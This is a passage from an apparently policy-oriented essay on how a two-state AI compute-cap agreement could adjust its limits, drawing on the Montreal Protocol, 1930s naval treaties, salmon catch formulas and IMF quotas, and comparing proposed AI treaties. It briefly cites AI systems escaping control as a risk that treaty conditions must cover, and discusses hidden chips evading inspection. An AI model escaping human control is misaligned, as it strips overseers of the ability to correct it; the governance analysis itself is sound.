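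Suppose 54 parties vote, the number that attended in London according to UNEP's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol*. Suppose also that 24 are industrial countries with 85 percent of consumption and 30 are developing countries with 15 percent. A proposal needs 36 votes. Under the old rule, all 24 industrial countries and 12 developing ones could impose a limit on the 18 developing countries that opposed it. Under the new rule, at least 16 developing countries would have to vote in favor. The 30 developing countries and six small industrial ones could also provide 36 votes, but their proposal would fail under either rule.

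Industrial countries were due to phase out CFCs first, while most developing countries had ten more years. Once industrial countries had stopped, nearly all the remaining consumption would have been in developing countries. If the parties had kept the old rule, those countries would then have held nearly all the power to block changes. Requiring separate majorities gave each group a veto regardless of how much it consumed. A compute agreement that weighted votes by installed chips would have the same defect as the old rule, because the supplier would have most of the votes at first and its share would shrink with every data centre the dependent state built.

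Developing countries had bargaining power in 1990 because the treaty couldn't work without them. According to UNEP's history, fewer than 10 of more than 140 developing countries had ratified the Protocol two years after its adoption. China and India were outside it and could expand their own CFC industries, so their outside option was improving, roughly as a chip-dependent state's does. To bring them in, the parties with the most power at the time agreed to the new voting rule and created the Multilateral Fund, through which industrial countries meet developing countries' extra costs of compliance. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Gallagher argues in a law journal study that the London bargain set the pattern for later environmental talks between rich and poor countries.

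The comparison is limited because the industrial countries gave up voting power over a chemical they were abandoning anyway, whereas a chip supplier would give up power over something it wants more of. The parties also had to change the voting rule by amendment, because Article 2(9) does not let them adjust it.

### How far the limits moved

In 1987 the negotiators could agree only to cut CFCs by half and to freeze halons, the chemicals in many fire extinguishers. Industrial countries had to hold CFC production and consumption at 1986 levels from mid-1989, then cut them to 20 percent below that level from mid-1993 and 50 percent below it from mid-1998. The 1990 adjustments, reproduced in the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), replaced the halving with a complete phase-out by 2000. The parties brought that date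 forward to 1996 in Copenhagen in 1992, according to the later text in the University of Oslo's *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987).

The table gives the CFC limit for industrial countries as a percentage of 1986 consumption. It leaves out exemptions, such as those for essential uses.

| Year | 1987 text | After the 1990 adjustments | After the 1992 adjustments |
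| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1993 | 100, then 80 from July | 100 | 100 |
| 1994 | 80 | 100 | 25 |
| 1995 | 80 | 50 | 25 |
| 1996 | 80 | 50 | 0 |
| 1997 | 80 | 15 | 0 |
| 1998 | 80, then 50 from July | 15 | 0 |
| 1999 | 50 | 15 | 0 |
| 2000 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Total allowed, in years of 1986 consumption | 5.75 | 3.45 | 1.5 |

Two adjustments in under three years cut the permitted total by almost three-quarters. The 1990 package also loosened one limit by dropping the 20 percent cut due in mid-1993 in return for much deeper cuts later. In the same adjustment, the parties promised to review the CFC schedule in 1992 with the aim of speeding it up.

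The limits on halons tightened even faster. The 1990 adjustments replaced the 1987 freeze with a phase-out by 2000, and the 1992 adjustments moved the deadline up to 1994. Both kept an exception for uses the parties agreed were essential. According to UNEP's history, all these changes came so quickly because the negotiators had underestimated both the damage to the ozone layer and how soon companies would find substitutes.

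The most demanding later adjustment concerned hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which companies adopted as less harmful replacements for CFCs. The parties had added HCFCs by amendment in 1992. Industrial countries were to cut consumption to 35 percent of their baseline by 2010 and nearly to zero by 2020, while developing countries only had to freeze theirs in 2016 and stop in 2040. In September 2007 the parties lowered the industrial countries' 2010 limit to 25 percent. Developing countries agreed to freeze consumption in 2013, cut it by 10 percent in 2015, 35 percent in 2020 and 67.5 percent in 2025, and end it in 2030. They may still use an average of 2.5 percent of their baseline a year until 2040 to service old equipment.

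China was by then the largest producer of HCFCs, and it accepted a phase-out ten years earlier than the one it had previously agreed to. This is the best evidence that a growing producer will agree to a tighter limit through an adjustment procedure. In return, the parties promised stable and sufficient money from the Multilateral Fund, and China had cleaner chemicals to switch to.

The 2007 adjustment also had a flaw that a compute agreement could easily repeat. It set developing countries' limits as percentages of their average use in 2009 and 2010, so a country that increased its use in those years raised its own limit. The parties had limited this incentive for CFCs in 1990. According to UNEP's *The London Amendment (1990)* (1990), a developing country's baseline was its average consumption from 1995 to 1997 or 0.3 kilograms a person, whichever was lower. A chip baseline should use a past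 year, or at least have a similar ceiling.

### Seven adjustments and no vote

UNEP's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* lists adjustments adopted at meetings in 1990, 1992, 1995, 1997, 1999, 2007 and 2018, sometimes several at once. The latest slightly relaxed the limits. Industrial countries may use a last 0.5 percent of their HCFC baseline until 2030, and the parties extended the permitted uses beyond cooling equipment to fire protection equipment, rocket engine manufacture and some burn treatments.

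The parties never put any of the seven adjustments to a vote. UNEP's history, written after the first six, records that they had taken every decision under the Protocol by consensus. They adopted the seventh, in 2018, the same way.

The parties avoid voting even on small matters. In November 2025 Russia objected to Czechia's bid for a seat on the committee that reviews compliance. The meeting ran past midnight, and the parties postponed the question rather than vote on it. Eight months later, at a special meeting in July 2026, they gave the seat to Azerbaijan by acclamation, according to UNEP's *Report of the Sixth Extraordinary Meeting of the Parties* (2026).

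The unused voting rule may still have mattered, because a government that knows it can lose a vote has more reason to compromise. The UN climate talks are a rough comparison. Their draft rules included a last-resort vote by a two-thirds majority, partly modelled on the ozone treaties, according to Carbon Brief's *The challenge of consensus decision-making in UN climate negotiations*. Governments never adopted that rule, so a few of them can hold up a decision. But no one can measure the effect of the Montreal Protocol's unused rule, and the climate talks would be harder under any voting rule because they concern the whole energy economy.

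### What an adjustment does in American law

A new limit that binds the United States internationally doesn't automatically bind an American company. Congress dealt with this in 1990 by adding a section on the ozone layer to the Clean Air Act. The Act defines the Montreal Protocol to include adjustments that the parties adopt. It also requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to speed up its schedule when the parties speed up theirs, and where the Act and the Protocol conflict, the stricter rule applies. The Act set a 2000 deadline for phasing out CFCs, and after the Copenhagen meeting the EPA moved it to 1996 by regulation, without another vote in Congress.

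This works only when the Protocol's limits are stricter than American law. American law would have ended production of methyl bromide, a farm fumigant, in 2001, while the Protocol's deadline after the 1997 adjustment was 2005. The United States could use the later date only after Congress amended the Clean Air Act in 1998.

The parties also take many decisions that are not adjustments, on matters such as exemptions and reporting. *The New International Law-Makers* (Wiersema 2023) distinguishes activity that creates clearly binding obligations from what it calls consensus-based activity, in which a meeting adopts a decision without needing each state's consent and dissenters cannot opt out.

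In *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), a federal appeals court held that such decisions were not law that American courts could enforce. The Protocol permitted some methyl bromide after 2005 for uses that the parties agreed were critical. In their decisions the parties had set conditions, including that users should draw on existing stocks first. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, argued that the EPA had allowed more new methyl bromide than those conditions permitted. The court said the decisions were international commitments, and governments had to settle disputes about them by negotiation. Treating them as law would have raised constitutional doubts, because an international meeting would have been making American law without Congress or the Senate.

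The ruling did not affect adjustments, because Congress had written them into the Act. But it shows a risk for a compute agreement that leaves important details to later meetings. If state A were the United States and the two governments lowered its cap from 10 million to 9 million by joint decision, an American cloud company might be able to ignore the new cap. Congress could prevent this by passing a statute that accepts in advance any adjusted limit within a stated range. If the statute had a "stricter rule applies" clause, cuts would take effect in American law at once, while increases would need action by Congress.

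### Why it worked for ozone, and what is different about chips

In 1986, a year before the Protocol was signed, DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, and an alliance of American producers and users dropped their opposition to global limits and announced their support. Companies could expect to sell substitutes, so a faster phase-out could create a new market for them while ending the market for CFCs. AI developers have no substitute for compute that would let them do the same work under a lower cap. Better algorithms come closest, but they also make the cap less effective.

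The Protocol also relies on financial help for developing countries. The Fund had about $240 million for its first three years, and in 2023 the parties agreed on almost $1 billion for 2024–2026. Half the members of its executive committee come from developing countries. Under the 1990 text, those countries' ability to meet their obligations depends on that finance and on access to technology. A developing country that can't comply because the help falls short may notify the parties, which may not start non-compliance proceedings against it until they have considered its case. A chip supplier could offer similar help through cloud access or licensed chips, but as with the H200, the buyer might not want to rely on it.

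The trade bans worked because most countries bought their CFCs abroad. A country that stayed out would have lost its suppliers, and UNEP's history credits the bans with helping to bring every country in, although the parties had never had to enforce them. The parties first suspended a member's trade in November 2025, when they barred North Korea from trading HCFCs with other parties until it returned to compliance. Such a sanction does little harm to a state that makes everything it needs. It is strong against a chip-dependent state today, but it weakens as the state relies less on imported chips, which is also why the state wants its cap raised.

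The limits also mostly got tighter. Every country loses from a thinner ozone layer, so a tighter limit on one party helps all the others, and new science usually gave them a common reason to act. A compute limit instead divides power between two rivals, so raising state B's cap leaves state A worse off even if the increase saves the agreement. The 1990 London bargain was the exception among the Protocol's changes, because the parties were also dividing votes and money.

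The Protocol limits how much of the controlled substances a country makes and imports each year and leaves existing equipment alone, so the 1992 adjustment didn't require anyone to scrap a refrigerator. But lowering a cap on a state's total chips forces the owner to switch off or give up chips it has paid for. A limit on new chips per year would be easier to adjust, but it would leave A's existing advantage in place.

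The panels can also check governments' reports against atmospheric measurements. Between 2013 and 2019, these measurements revealed emissions of one CFC that no country had reported, and the parties resolved the case. The parties have been less successful with HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas. The panels put unreported emissions at 9.6 to 13.3 thousand tonnes in 2023 and traced an estimated 30 to 50 percent of them to eastern China. The Chinese delegation replied that it was investigating and asked why others weren't doing the same. The panels published a finding that embarrassed a powerful party, but the gap remains unexplained years later. Atmospheric measurements can't detect hidden chips, so a panel on compute would depend on inspectors, sales records and intelligence from the two governments.

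### A version for two parties

With only two parties, both of the Protocol's voting rules would require both states to agree, because a two-thirds majority of two states is both of them and separate majorities would come from groups with one member each. If the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea joined a compute agreement, requiring separate majorities of suppliers and buyers would still give China, as the only buyer, a veto, so voting would only settle disagreements among the suppliers.

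Two rivals could keep the rest of the procedure but replace the vote with a default, so that a limit takes effect unless they agree otherwise. The original Protocol had such a default for its 50 percent cut, which was to apply from 1998 unless two-thirds of the voting parties, representing at least two-thirds of total consumption, decided otherwise. The parties replaced the clause in 1990, before it could be tested.

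In a compute agreement, a joint technical panel would publish a figure for each cap every year, and the figure would take effect after, say, 90 days unless both governments agreed on a different one. This is simpler than a full renegotiation, and unlike a formula it leaves room for judgment. Some draft AI treaties already give a standing body some power over thresholds.

The presumption changes what happens when talks fail. In year 3 of the 100-a-year example, failed talks leave the split at 65 and 35 if the old terms continue, while the threat of a lapse moves it to 56 and 44. If the panel's figure implies 60 and 40, the presumption gives the states that split, so neither gains by stalling. They don't need to make threats, because each does better by staying than by leaving.

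The panel needs a way to reach a figure when its members disagree, or the deadlock will move from the governments to their experts. One method is to take the middle of three estimates, one from each government's experts and one from a neutral team that the two governments choose when they sign. If A's experts say B's cap should be 3.2 million, B's say 5 million and the neutral team says 4 million, the figure is 4 million. It would still be 4 million if B's experts asked for 8 million, so they gain nothing by exaggerating. The weakness is that the neutral team usually decides the result, and both governments would have reason to pressure or spy on it.

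A bounded range limits the damage from a bad figure. The panel could move B's cap only between 3 million and some ceiling, and by no more than half a million a year. Anything beyond that would require an amendment. Gan's model could help set the ceiling, because a higher cap lets B catch up faster after a secret breach. In the table, A's cap stays at 10 million. The catch-up times for 3 and 6 million are the earlier estimates, and those for 4 and 5 million are interpolated between them.

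| B's cap, in H100-equivalents | A's advantage | B's catch-up time after a breach | Long enough to monitor affordably (6.89 months)? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 million | 3.3 to 1 | 9.3 months | Yes |
| 4 million | 2.5 to 1 | 8.0 months | Yes |
| 5 million | 2 to 1 | 7.1 months | Barely |
| 6 million | 1.7 to 1 | 6.5 months | No |

With a ceiling of 5 million, A would have twice B's compute, the same ratio B could expect in a race once its factories had improved. The adjustment procedure could therefore offset that much of the decline in chip dependence before a breach became too quick to respond to. If B's position improved further, the governments would have to bargain again. At half a million a year, reaching the ceiling would take four years, which protects A against sudden changes but could be too slow if B made a breakthrough in lithography.

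The range of figures that both sides can accept also narrows over time. In year 3 of the example, both states stay in the agreement if the dependent state gets between 32, which it could get alone, and 56. By year 12, it must get between 68 and 74. An error of 5 would be harmless in year 3 but could drive one side out in year 12, so the presumption works best early in an agreement, while there is still a large surplus to share.

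A compute panel would also have to work faster than the ozone panels. If it reported every year and its figures took effect in 90 days, the caps could be adjusted for a change in chip output within about 15 months at most, and sooner if either government could ask for an early report. Each increase in B's cap should wait until inspectors have increased how often they check to match the shorter catch-up time. Otherwise B would get the extra chips before the extra inspections began, and those inspections might never happen.

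Governments may refuse to let an outside panel set a limit that affects their security. Kratsios's remark about "global governance" suggests that the White House would refuse, and Beijing guards its chip data closely. A milder version would let each government block only one of the panel's figures during a five-year term, keeping the old cap for another year.

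## Limits that change by formula or trigger

Two governments that won't let a panel set their caps can instead agree on a rule when they sign. Under a formula, the limit changes automatically with some measured quantity. Under a trigger, a specified event either permits a party to exceed the limit or requires the parties to change it. Somebody still has to judge whether the event has happened, and often how large the response should be.

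### The naval escalator clauses

The London Naval Treaty of 1930 limited the tonnage of cruisers, destroyers and submarines that Britain, the United States and Japan could keep. France and Italy stayed out of those limits, and their rivalry in the Mediterranean threatened Britain. The other three therefore added Article 21 as an afterthought, according to the New Zealand Herald's *Competitive Naval Policies* (1936). The article, which became known as the escalator clause, let a party exceed its limits if it believed that an outsider's new ships materially affected its security. The party had to tell the others how much it would add and why, and they could then make "a proportionate increase" in the same category, according to the text held by the National Library of New Zealand.

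Britain invoked Article 21 in July 1936 to keep 40,000 tons of old destroyers above its quota of 150,000. European states had begun or planned more than 70 submarines, and Britain had only 27 new destroyers to replace 117 old ones. The United States "very reluctantly" kept an extra 40,000 tons too, according to *Naval Treaty* in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive. Japan claimed 28,000 tons but lacked enough old destroyers to reach that figure, so it proposed to keep surplus submarines as well. Washington accepted that Japan was the "sole judge" of its own security, but only if Japan invoked Article 21 itself, according to the Office of the Historian. Within two months, the clause had loosened limits in the Pacific, although it was written for the Mediterranean.

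A compute agreement could spread an increase in the same way. Suppose one of A's allies, outside the agreement, builds 2 million H100-equivalents. B feels threatened and raises its cap from 3 million to 4 million. A proportionate increase then takes A's cap from 10 million to 13.3 million, even though A's own ally caused the problem. B's disadvantage grows from 7 million to 9.3 million.

The second London treaty, which Britain, France and the United States signed in March 1936, limited the size and guns of individual ships instead of total tonnage. Its text, in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, limited battleship guns to 14 inches, but the limit would rise to 16 if any party to the Washington treaty failed to accept 14 by April 1937. Japan didn't accept, and the limit rose without another negotiation. Under Article 25, by contrast, if an outsider authorised, built or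 acquired a ship beyond the limits, a party could give notice that it would exceed them too. The parties then had three months to consult on keeping the departures small, after which each was free to act unless they had agreed otherwise.

By early 1938 there were persistent reports that Japan was building battleships above the 35,000-ton limit. Foreign Secretary Anthony Eden told Parliament that the three governments had asked Tokyo for explicit assurances that the reports were false, according to Hansard (1938), the record of British parliamentary debates. Britain set a deadline of 20 February and warned that it would treat silence as a breach, according to the Manawatu Standard's *Text of Notes* (1938). Japan refused to answer. In a telegram to London on 8 March, US Secretary of State Cordell Hull (1938) admitted that there was "no completely convincing evidence" of an oversized ship, but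 he still wanted to invoke the clause and set no new upper limit.

Britain and the United States gave notice around the start of April. France held back, saying it would act only if another European power exceeded the limit (Papers Past's *Naval Force*). On 30 June the three governments signed a protocol that raised the limit to 45,000 tons. According to Hansard, First Lord of the Admiralty Duff Cooper said this was higher than Britain wanted but the lowest figure they could agree on, and that Britain would stay at 40,000 for now. Germany signed a similar protocol the same day, and Italy accepted the new limit in December.

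The suspicion was correct, but the new figure was far too low to match what Japan was building. Japan had begun the battleship *Yamato* in November 1937, and World War II Database gives its standard displacement as 65,027 tons. According to NavWeaps, US naval intelligence still put the class at 35,000 tons in October 1942. The trigger required knowing only that a breach had occurred, not how large it was, which a sensible response also depended on.

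Even so, the clause let the parties respond without ending the treaty, and it kept some limit in place until war began in 1939. The British deadline is also worth copying, because if a party to a compute agreement refused to supply the required data by a set date, its rivals could respond without proving what it was hiding.

### Salmon catches tied to the number of fish

Salmon hatched in US or Canadian rivers swim past the other country's fishing boats on their way home. Under the Pacific Salmon Treaty of 1985, each country was to receive benefits equivalent to the production of salmon from its own waters, but the negotiators put off deciding how to measure this and relied heavily on fixed catch ceilings instead. For example, Washington State boats could catch 7 million sockeye from Canada's Fraser River in each of two four-year periods.

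Miller's *North American Pacific Salmon* explains that the ocean then warmed, which helped northern salmon and harmed southern ones. Alaska's catch rose from under 22 million fish in 1974 to almost 218 million in 1995, and its boats also caught more Canadian salmon. Canada couldn't make up the difference, because the southern fish it caught were becoming scarce. Alaska saw no reason to concede anything, and in 1993 the two countries failed to agree on a full set of new limits. Canada adopted an "aggressive fishing strategy" in 1994. In 1997 about 150 Canadian boats blockaded an Alaskan ferry for three days.

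The agreement of 30 June 1999 under the Pacific Salmon Treaty replaced many fixed catch ceilings with limits that depended on salmon abundance (Congressional Research Service, *The Pacific Salmon Treaty*, 2009). For 12 years, the United States would get 16.5 percent of the allowable catch of Fraser sockeye, down from an average of 20.5 percent since 1985. If the allowable catch was 10 million fish, American boats could take 1.65 million, and if it was 4 million, they could take 660,000. The old ceiling, which averaged 1.75 million fish a year, would have given them 17.5 percent of the larger catch and 44 percent of the smaller one.

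Miller attributes the agreement largely to the collapse of some Canadian stocks, which made Canada care more about saving fish than about dividing them equally, so the formula did not break the deadlock by itself. The two governments set aside the dispute over fairness and left Alaska's catch roughly unchanged, and the United States compensated Canada indirectly by promising $140 million for the funds.

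Some of the bargaining was then over the index. In 2000, Alaskan officials disputed a recalibration of the model that estimates chinook salmon numbers, because the new figures would have cut their catch substantially. A formula for coho salmon, due in 2000, took until early 2002, partly because Canada lacked the data. But scientists from both countries had built the chinook model together and could reproduce each other's results, so they could at least argue about the same assumptions.

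The current chinook rules still use abundance and run from 2019 to 2028, according to the Alaska Department of Fish and Game (2019). The process for updating the treaty's fishing rules was on the Pacific Salmon Commission's (2026) agenda in February. The countries use a formula with a limited term, so they negotiate its design every decade or so instead of each year's catch.

Two countries that share a salmon fishery can do little to change the ocean's salmon population in a given year, but a state can decide how many chips it makes and imports.

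### Why the IMF's formula has not moved shares by itself

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) assigns each member a quota, which determines how much money the member contributes and largely determines its votes. The IMF must review quotas at least every five years. Since 2008 it has used a formula to calculate what each member's share should be. The formula gives a weight of 50 percent to the size of the member's economy, 30 percent to its openness to trade and finance, 15 percent to the variability of its foreign earnings, and 5 percent to its reserves. A final step slightly reduces the shares of the largest members.

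The IMF's quota formula is only a guide. Changing any quota takes 85 percent of the votes, and the United States has about 16.5 percent, so it can block any change alone. In 2010 the members agreed to move more than 6 percent of total quotas to fast-growing and underrepresented countries, but the change took effect only in January 2016, after the US Congress approved it. China's share then rose from 4 to 6.4 percent. The next review ended in 2020 with no increase. In the one after that, the members agreed in December 2023 to raise all quotas by half in proportion to existing ones, which left every share the same. By then the formula gave China roughly twice its actual share.

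The United States loses little by blocking a review, because its old share stays in force. A chip supplier would be in the same position if both governments had to approve each new result of a compute formula. For the formula to work, its result must take effect automatically unless both governments agree otherwise.

### A formula for state B's cap

Suppose A and B agree that B's cap, as a fraction of A's, will depend on the domestic share of B's new chips. The fraction is 0.30 when B makes 20 percent of its new chips or fewer, and 0.80 when it makes 90 percent or more. In between, it rises in a straight line:

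B's fraction = 0.30 + (share − 0.20) × 0.50/0.70

At a domestic share of 55 percent, the formula gives 0.30 + 0.35 × 0.714, or 0.55. If A's cap is 10 million H100-equivalents, B's is 5.5 million. Each percentage point of domestic share changes B's cap by about 71,000 H100-equivalents.

A formula could improve B's terms in small steps after one hard negotiation, rather than one at each step. In the 100-a-year example, the supplier did best with frequent small concessions but had to attend up to ten reviews to make them.

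That negotiation would have to settle what to count. By IDC's count of chips, China's domestic share was at least 47 percent in the first half of 2026, which would already give B a cap of 4.9 million. If the parties counted compute instead, and Huawei and Nvidia were the only suppliers, the share could be anywhere from an eighth to three-quarters, depending on which chips Nvidia sold, and B's cap would be between 3 million and 6.9 million. An honest disagreement over definitions could therefore affect the cap more than deliberate misreporting.

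If B overstates its share by 10 percentage points, its cap rises by 714,000. A limit on how much the cap can change each year would delay that gain. The table shows a case in which B's true share rises by 5 points a year from 20 percent, B overstates it by 10 points from year 1, and B's cap can't rise by more than 500,000 a year.

| Year | True domestic share | B's cap if it reports honestly | Cap if it overstates, with no ceiling on change | Cap if it overstates, with the ceiling |
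| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 25% | 3.36 million | 4.07 million | 3.50 million |
| 2 | 30% | 3.71 million | 4.43 million | 4.00 million |
| 3 | 35% | 4.07 million | 4.79 million | 4.50 million |
| 4 | 40% | 4.43 million | 5.14 million | 5.00 million |
| 5 | 45% | 4.79 million | 5.50 million | 5.50 million |

With the ceiling, the lie gains B only about 140,000 in the first year, and B needs five years to collect the full amount, so inspectors have five years to find the lie. But the ceiling also holds back an honest state whose industry grows quickly. If B's true share rose by 10 points a year, B would reach 0.80 in year 7 under the formula alone, but only in year 10 with the ceiling.

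Random inspections would easily catch some lies. If B reports a domestic share of 65 percent when the truth is 55, and does so by relabelling foreign chips, about one in every six or seven of its "domestic" chips is foreign. Inspectors who opened 20 of them at random would find at least one relabelled chip 96 percent of the time, provided they could recognise its origin. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose random testing to catch tampering with chips that could prove how their owners use them. They calculate that sampling one chip in a thousand would catch a batch of 1,000 compromised chips 63 percent of the time. Sampling doesn't help with chips that inspectors never see, but B would have to hide about a third of its foreign chips to raise its reported share from 55 to 65 percent that way. The supplier's sales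 records would expose missing legal purchases but not smuggled ones.

Either side could change B's domestic share, and so its cap, without misreporting anything. Suppose B makes 1 million H100-equivalents a year and imports another 1 million, so its domestic share is 50 percent. If B halved its imports, the share would rise to 67 percent and its cap from 5.1 million to 6.3 million, without its factories making any more chips. This is plausible, since Beijing already rations some American chips. The supplier could instead sell B another 1 million, which would cut the share to 33 percent and the cap to 3.9 million.

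The formula also gives states a large reward for building real factories. If B replaces 200,000 of its 1 million imports with chips of its own, its share rises by 10 points and its cap by 714,000, so each chip it makes raises its cap by more than three chips. A state would build more than it needed before each calculation, just as it would before a scheduled review. The ceiling on yearly change weakens this incentive too, because a state that builds faster than the ceiling permits gains nothing extra until later.

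Domestic share can be a poor measure of bargaining power. A state that makes 2 million H100-equivalents a year and imports 6 million has a domestic share of 25 percent and a fraction of 0.34 under the formula. A state that makes 500,000 and imports none has a share of 100 percent and a fraction of 0.80. Yet the first state could make four times as much after a cutoff, so its outside option is much better. An index of domestic output would avoid this error, and neither side could change it by trading more or less. But it would be harder to verify and would reward building factories even more directly.

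The formula also does not account for how quickly A could respond to a secret breach. B's cap passes 5 million at a domestic share of 48 percent. By the earlier estimates from Gan's model, at 55 percent B would need about 6.8 months to catch up after breaching a pause, which is the limit of what the two states could afford to monitor. At the formula's maximum cap of 8 million, B would need less than six months. Drafters who trusted that model could stop the fraction at 0.50. Or they could let it keep rising and lower A's cap to 6.25 million by the time B's fraction reaches 0.80, which would keep B at or below 5 million but leave A with less compute to respond with.

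### Lowering the training threshold as algorithms improve

A limit on training runs needs an index that lowers it over time, because better algorithms make a fixed threshold less restrictive every year. Scher and colleagues propose a cautious limit of 10^24 FLOP, which is below the computation used for some open models of 2025, such as DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. Earlier estimates were closer to threefold. The threshold has to fall as fast as efficiency improves to keep the capability of the largest permitted run constant. The last column shows how long 16 H100s, the largest unmonitored cluster in Scher and colleagues' plan, would take to reach the falling threshold.

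| Years after signing | Threshold if efficiency rises threefold a year (FLOP) | Threshold if it rises sixfold a year (FLOP) | Time for 16 H100s to reach the sixfold threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10^24 | 10^24 | 2 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 1.7 × 10^23 | 4 months |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 2.8 × 10^22 | 20 days |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 4.6 × 10^21 | 3 days |

By the third year at the sixfold rate, the ban would cover runs smaller than 10^22 FLOP, which Scher and colleagues would originally have allowed without any approval. The lower threshold would be hard to enforce. To keep an unmonitored cluster from reaching it in less than two years, the parties would have to cut the cluster's permitted size from 16 chips to fewer than three after one year, and to less than one after two. Inspectors would then have to watch every advanced chip, including those in small laboratories and companies.

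An error in this index also compounds. If the treaty assumes threefold yearly progress and the true rate is sixfold, after three years developers can legally train with eight times the effective computation the drafters intended. A ceiling on yearly change, which protects A from a bad figure in the chip formula, would make this worse by keeping the threshold too high.

The drafters could have a technical body measure the rate every year. It would find how much computation the best known methods need to reach a fixed test score, and set the threshold from the result. The body couldn't measure methods that a company or government kept secret, and its tests would involve some of the research that the agreement is meant to restrict. Scher and colleagues want to ban research that advances AI towards superintelligence, partly because a limit on computation can't hold back progress in algorithms.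 If that ban worked, the threshold would need to fall only slowly, and a treaty that assumed continued sixfold progress would forbid more and more harmless work for no gain in safety.

The same problem affects the definition of an AI chip, because a chip that seems minor at signing may matter once algorithms improve. Aarne and Petrie recommend that states monitor and renegotiate the thresholds that determine which chips count as AI chips. A trigger suits this better than a formula. If the technical body found that a model trained below the threshold had matched a banned one on agreed tests, the threshold could drop tenfold immediately while the governments met to set a new one. They would negotiate under the stricter limit, so a government that wanted to train larger models would have no reason to stall.

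## What proposed AI agreements say about duration, revision and exit

Proposed AI agreements mostly leave later changes to negotiation rather than formulas. Four proposals published since 2025 are detailed enough to compare, and each limits something different. Scher and colleagues would ban large training runs and some AI research. Finke assumes a ceiling on training compute that binds China and the NATO states, and asks when they should raise it. The AI Futures Project's Plan A, released in July 2026, calls for delaying superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans at every mental task) until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Aarne and Petrie would fit AI chips with a tamper-resistant processor that can prove what the chip has computed or refuse to run forbidden work, and describe agreements that states could build on such chips.

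None of the four proposals limits each country to a set number of chips, as the hypothetical cap of 10 million and 3 million does. Aarne and Petrie come closest by listing a cap on total data-centre compute as one way to preserve the balance of power between states.

### How long the limits last

Scher and colleagues want the restrictions to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, which could take decades. They suggest that researchers would first need a record, over years, of solving alignment problems, or getting AI systems to pursue the goals their designers intend. Experts would also have to agree that the methods work on superintelligence, and governments would need strong controls on misuse and a monitored global project to continue development. Scher and colleagues think a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough.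 World leaders could end a long halt early if they later decided that a shorter one was acceptable.

Finke recommends a term of exactly five years. At the start, the parties would create an organisation to work out the conditions under which they could safely relax the agreement's limits. The conditions would have to cover AI systems that escape control, catastrophic misuse, and severe disruption of society. Finke takes the idea from the 1985 Vienna Convention, the ozone treaty that preceded the Montreal Protocol, whose members agreed to do research before they agreed on any limits. He expects AI to advance too fast to wait for research, so his limits would apply at once and the parties would work out the conditions for relaxing them later.

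Plan A would last a decade or two, according to *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a summary by the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote small parts of the plan. In the early 2030s, American and Chinese companies would train stronger systems in monitored data centres, under a ceiling on capability that both governments raise together. In the mid-2030s the companies would pause once their systems were about as able as the most gifted humans, and use those systems to work on alignment. The AI Futures Project thinks this work might be finished by about 2040.

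Alexander gives three main reasons not to take longer. First, arms control agreements tend to break down after a few decades at most. Second, better chips and algorithms will eventually let somebody train a dangerous system on the hardware of a university laboratory, and inspectors could not find all such hardware. Third, inspectors will miss some chips from the start. The AI Futures Project estimates that they could locate 98.5 percent of existing chips, and that a state using the other 1.5 percent for a secret programme would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

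The tolerable number of hidden chips therefore depends on what the agreement limits. If state B hid 1.5 percent of 3 million H100-equivalents, it would have 45,000. With the work spread perfectly across them, these chips could perform 10^24 FLOP, the largest run that Scher and colleagues would allow, in about six hours, and would break the limit soon after. The AI Futures Project, however, would expect Plan A to hold for ten years despite the same number of hidden chips. Scher and colleagues argue that the danger comes from the number of unmonitored chips rather than their share of the total, which is why their draft puts so much effort into finding existing chips.

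Aarne and Petrie set no end date for their proposed agreement. In one version, each set of rules that the chips enforce expires after a short period, for example three months, and perhaps one month at first in case the rules contain errors. A chip that hasn't received new rules by the deadline locks itself. The agreement's terms would therefore come up for approval several times a year.

### Finke's tests for relaxing a limit

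Finke uses the term "relaxation condition" for an event that allows the parties to raise the limit. He grades seven types of condition on four criteria. A condition is accurate if it shows whether the risks of AI have fallen, even when companies try to satisfy it without reducing those risks. It is verifiable if everybody can tell when it has been met. It preserves sovereignty if a state that changes its mind has a plausible way out, and it has precedent if earlier treaties successfully used something similar. Finke ranks accuracy highest, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent.

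The grades below are Finke's. The totals are illustrative. They count low, medium and high as 1, 2 and 3 and weight the criteria 4, 3, 2 and 1 in his order, so they can range from 10 to 30.

| Condition | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent | Illustrative total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No condition, so the limit stays | Medium | Low | High | Medium | 19 |
| Fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High | 19 |
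| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium | 17 |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low | 21 |
| A single global AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low | 18 |
| Progress in safety research and social resilience | High | Medium | Medium | Low | 23 |
| Conditions that a new body specifies later | Not graded | High | Not graded | Medium | None |

Progress in safety ranks first under these weights, but a fixed time limit would rank first if all four criteria counted equally. The case against simple expiry therefore depends on how much the parties care about accuracy. Finke grades time limits low on accuracy because developers who expect the agreement to lapse can spend its last years preparing to race. The expiry date also gives everyone with an interest in the outcome a date to focus their lobbying on.

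The other conditions could be manipulated too. Someone who wanted to keep the limits could deliberately cause an AI incident. A calm period under the limits would also be weak evidence that development without them would be safe.

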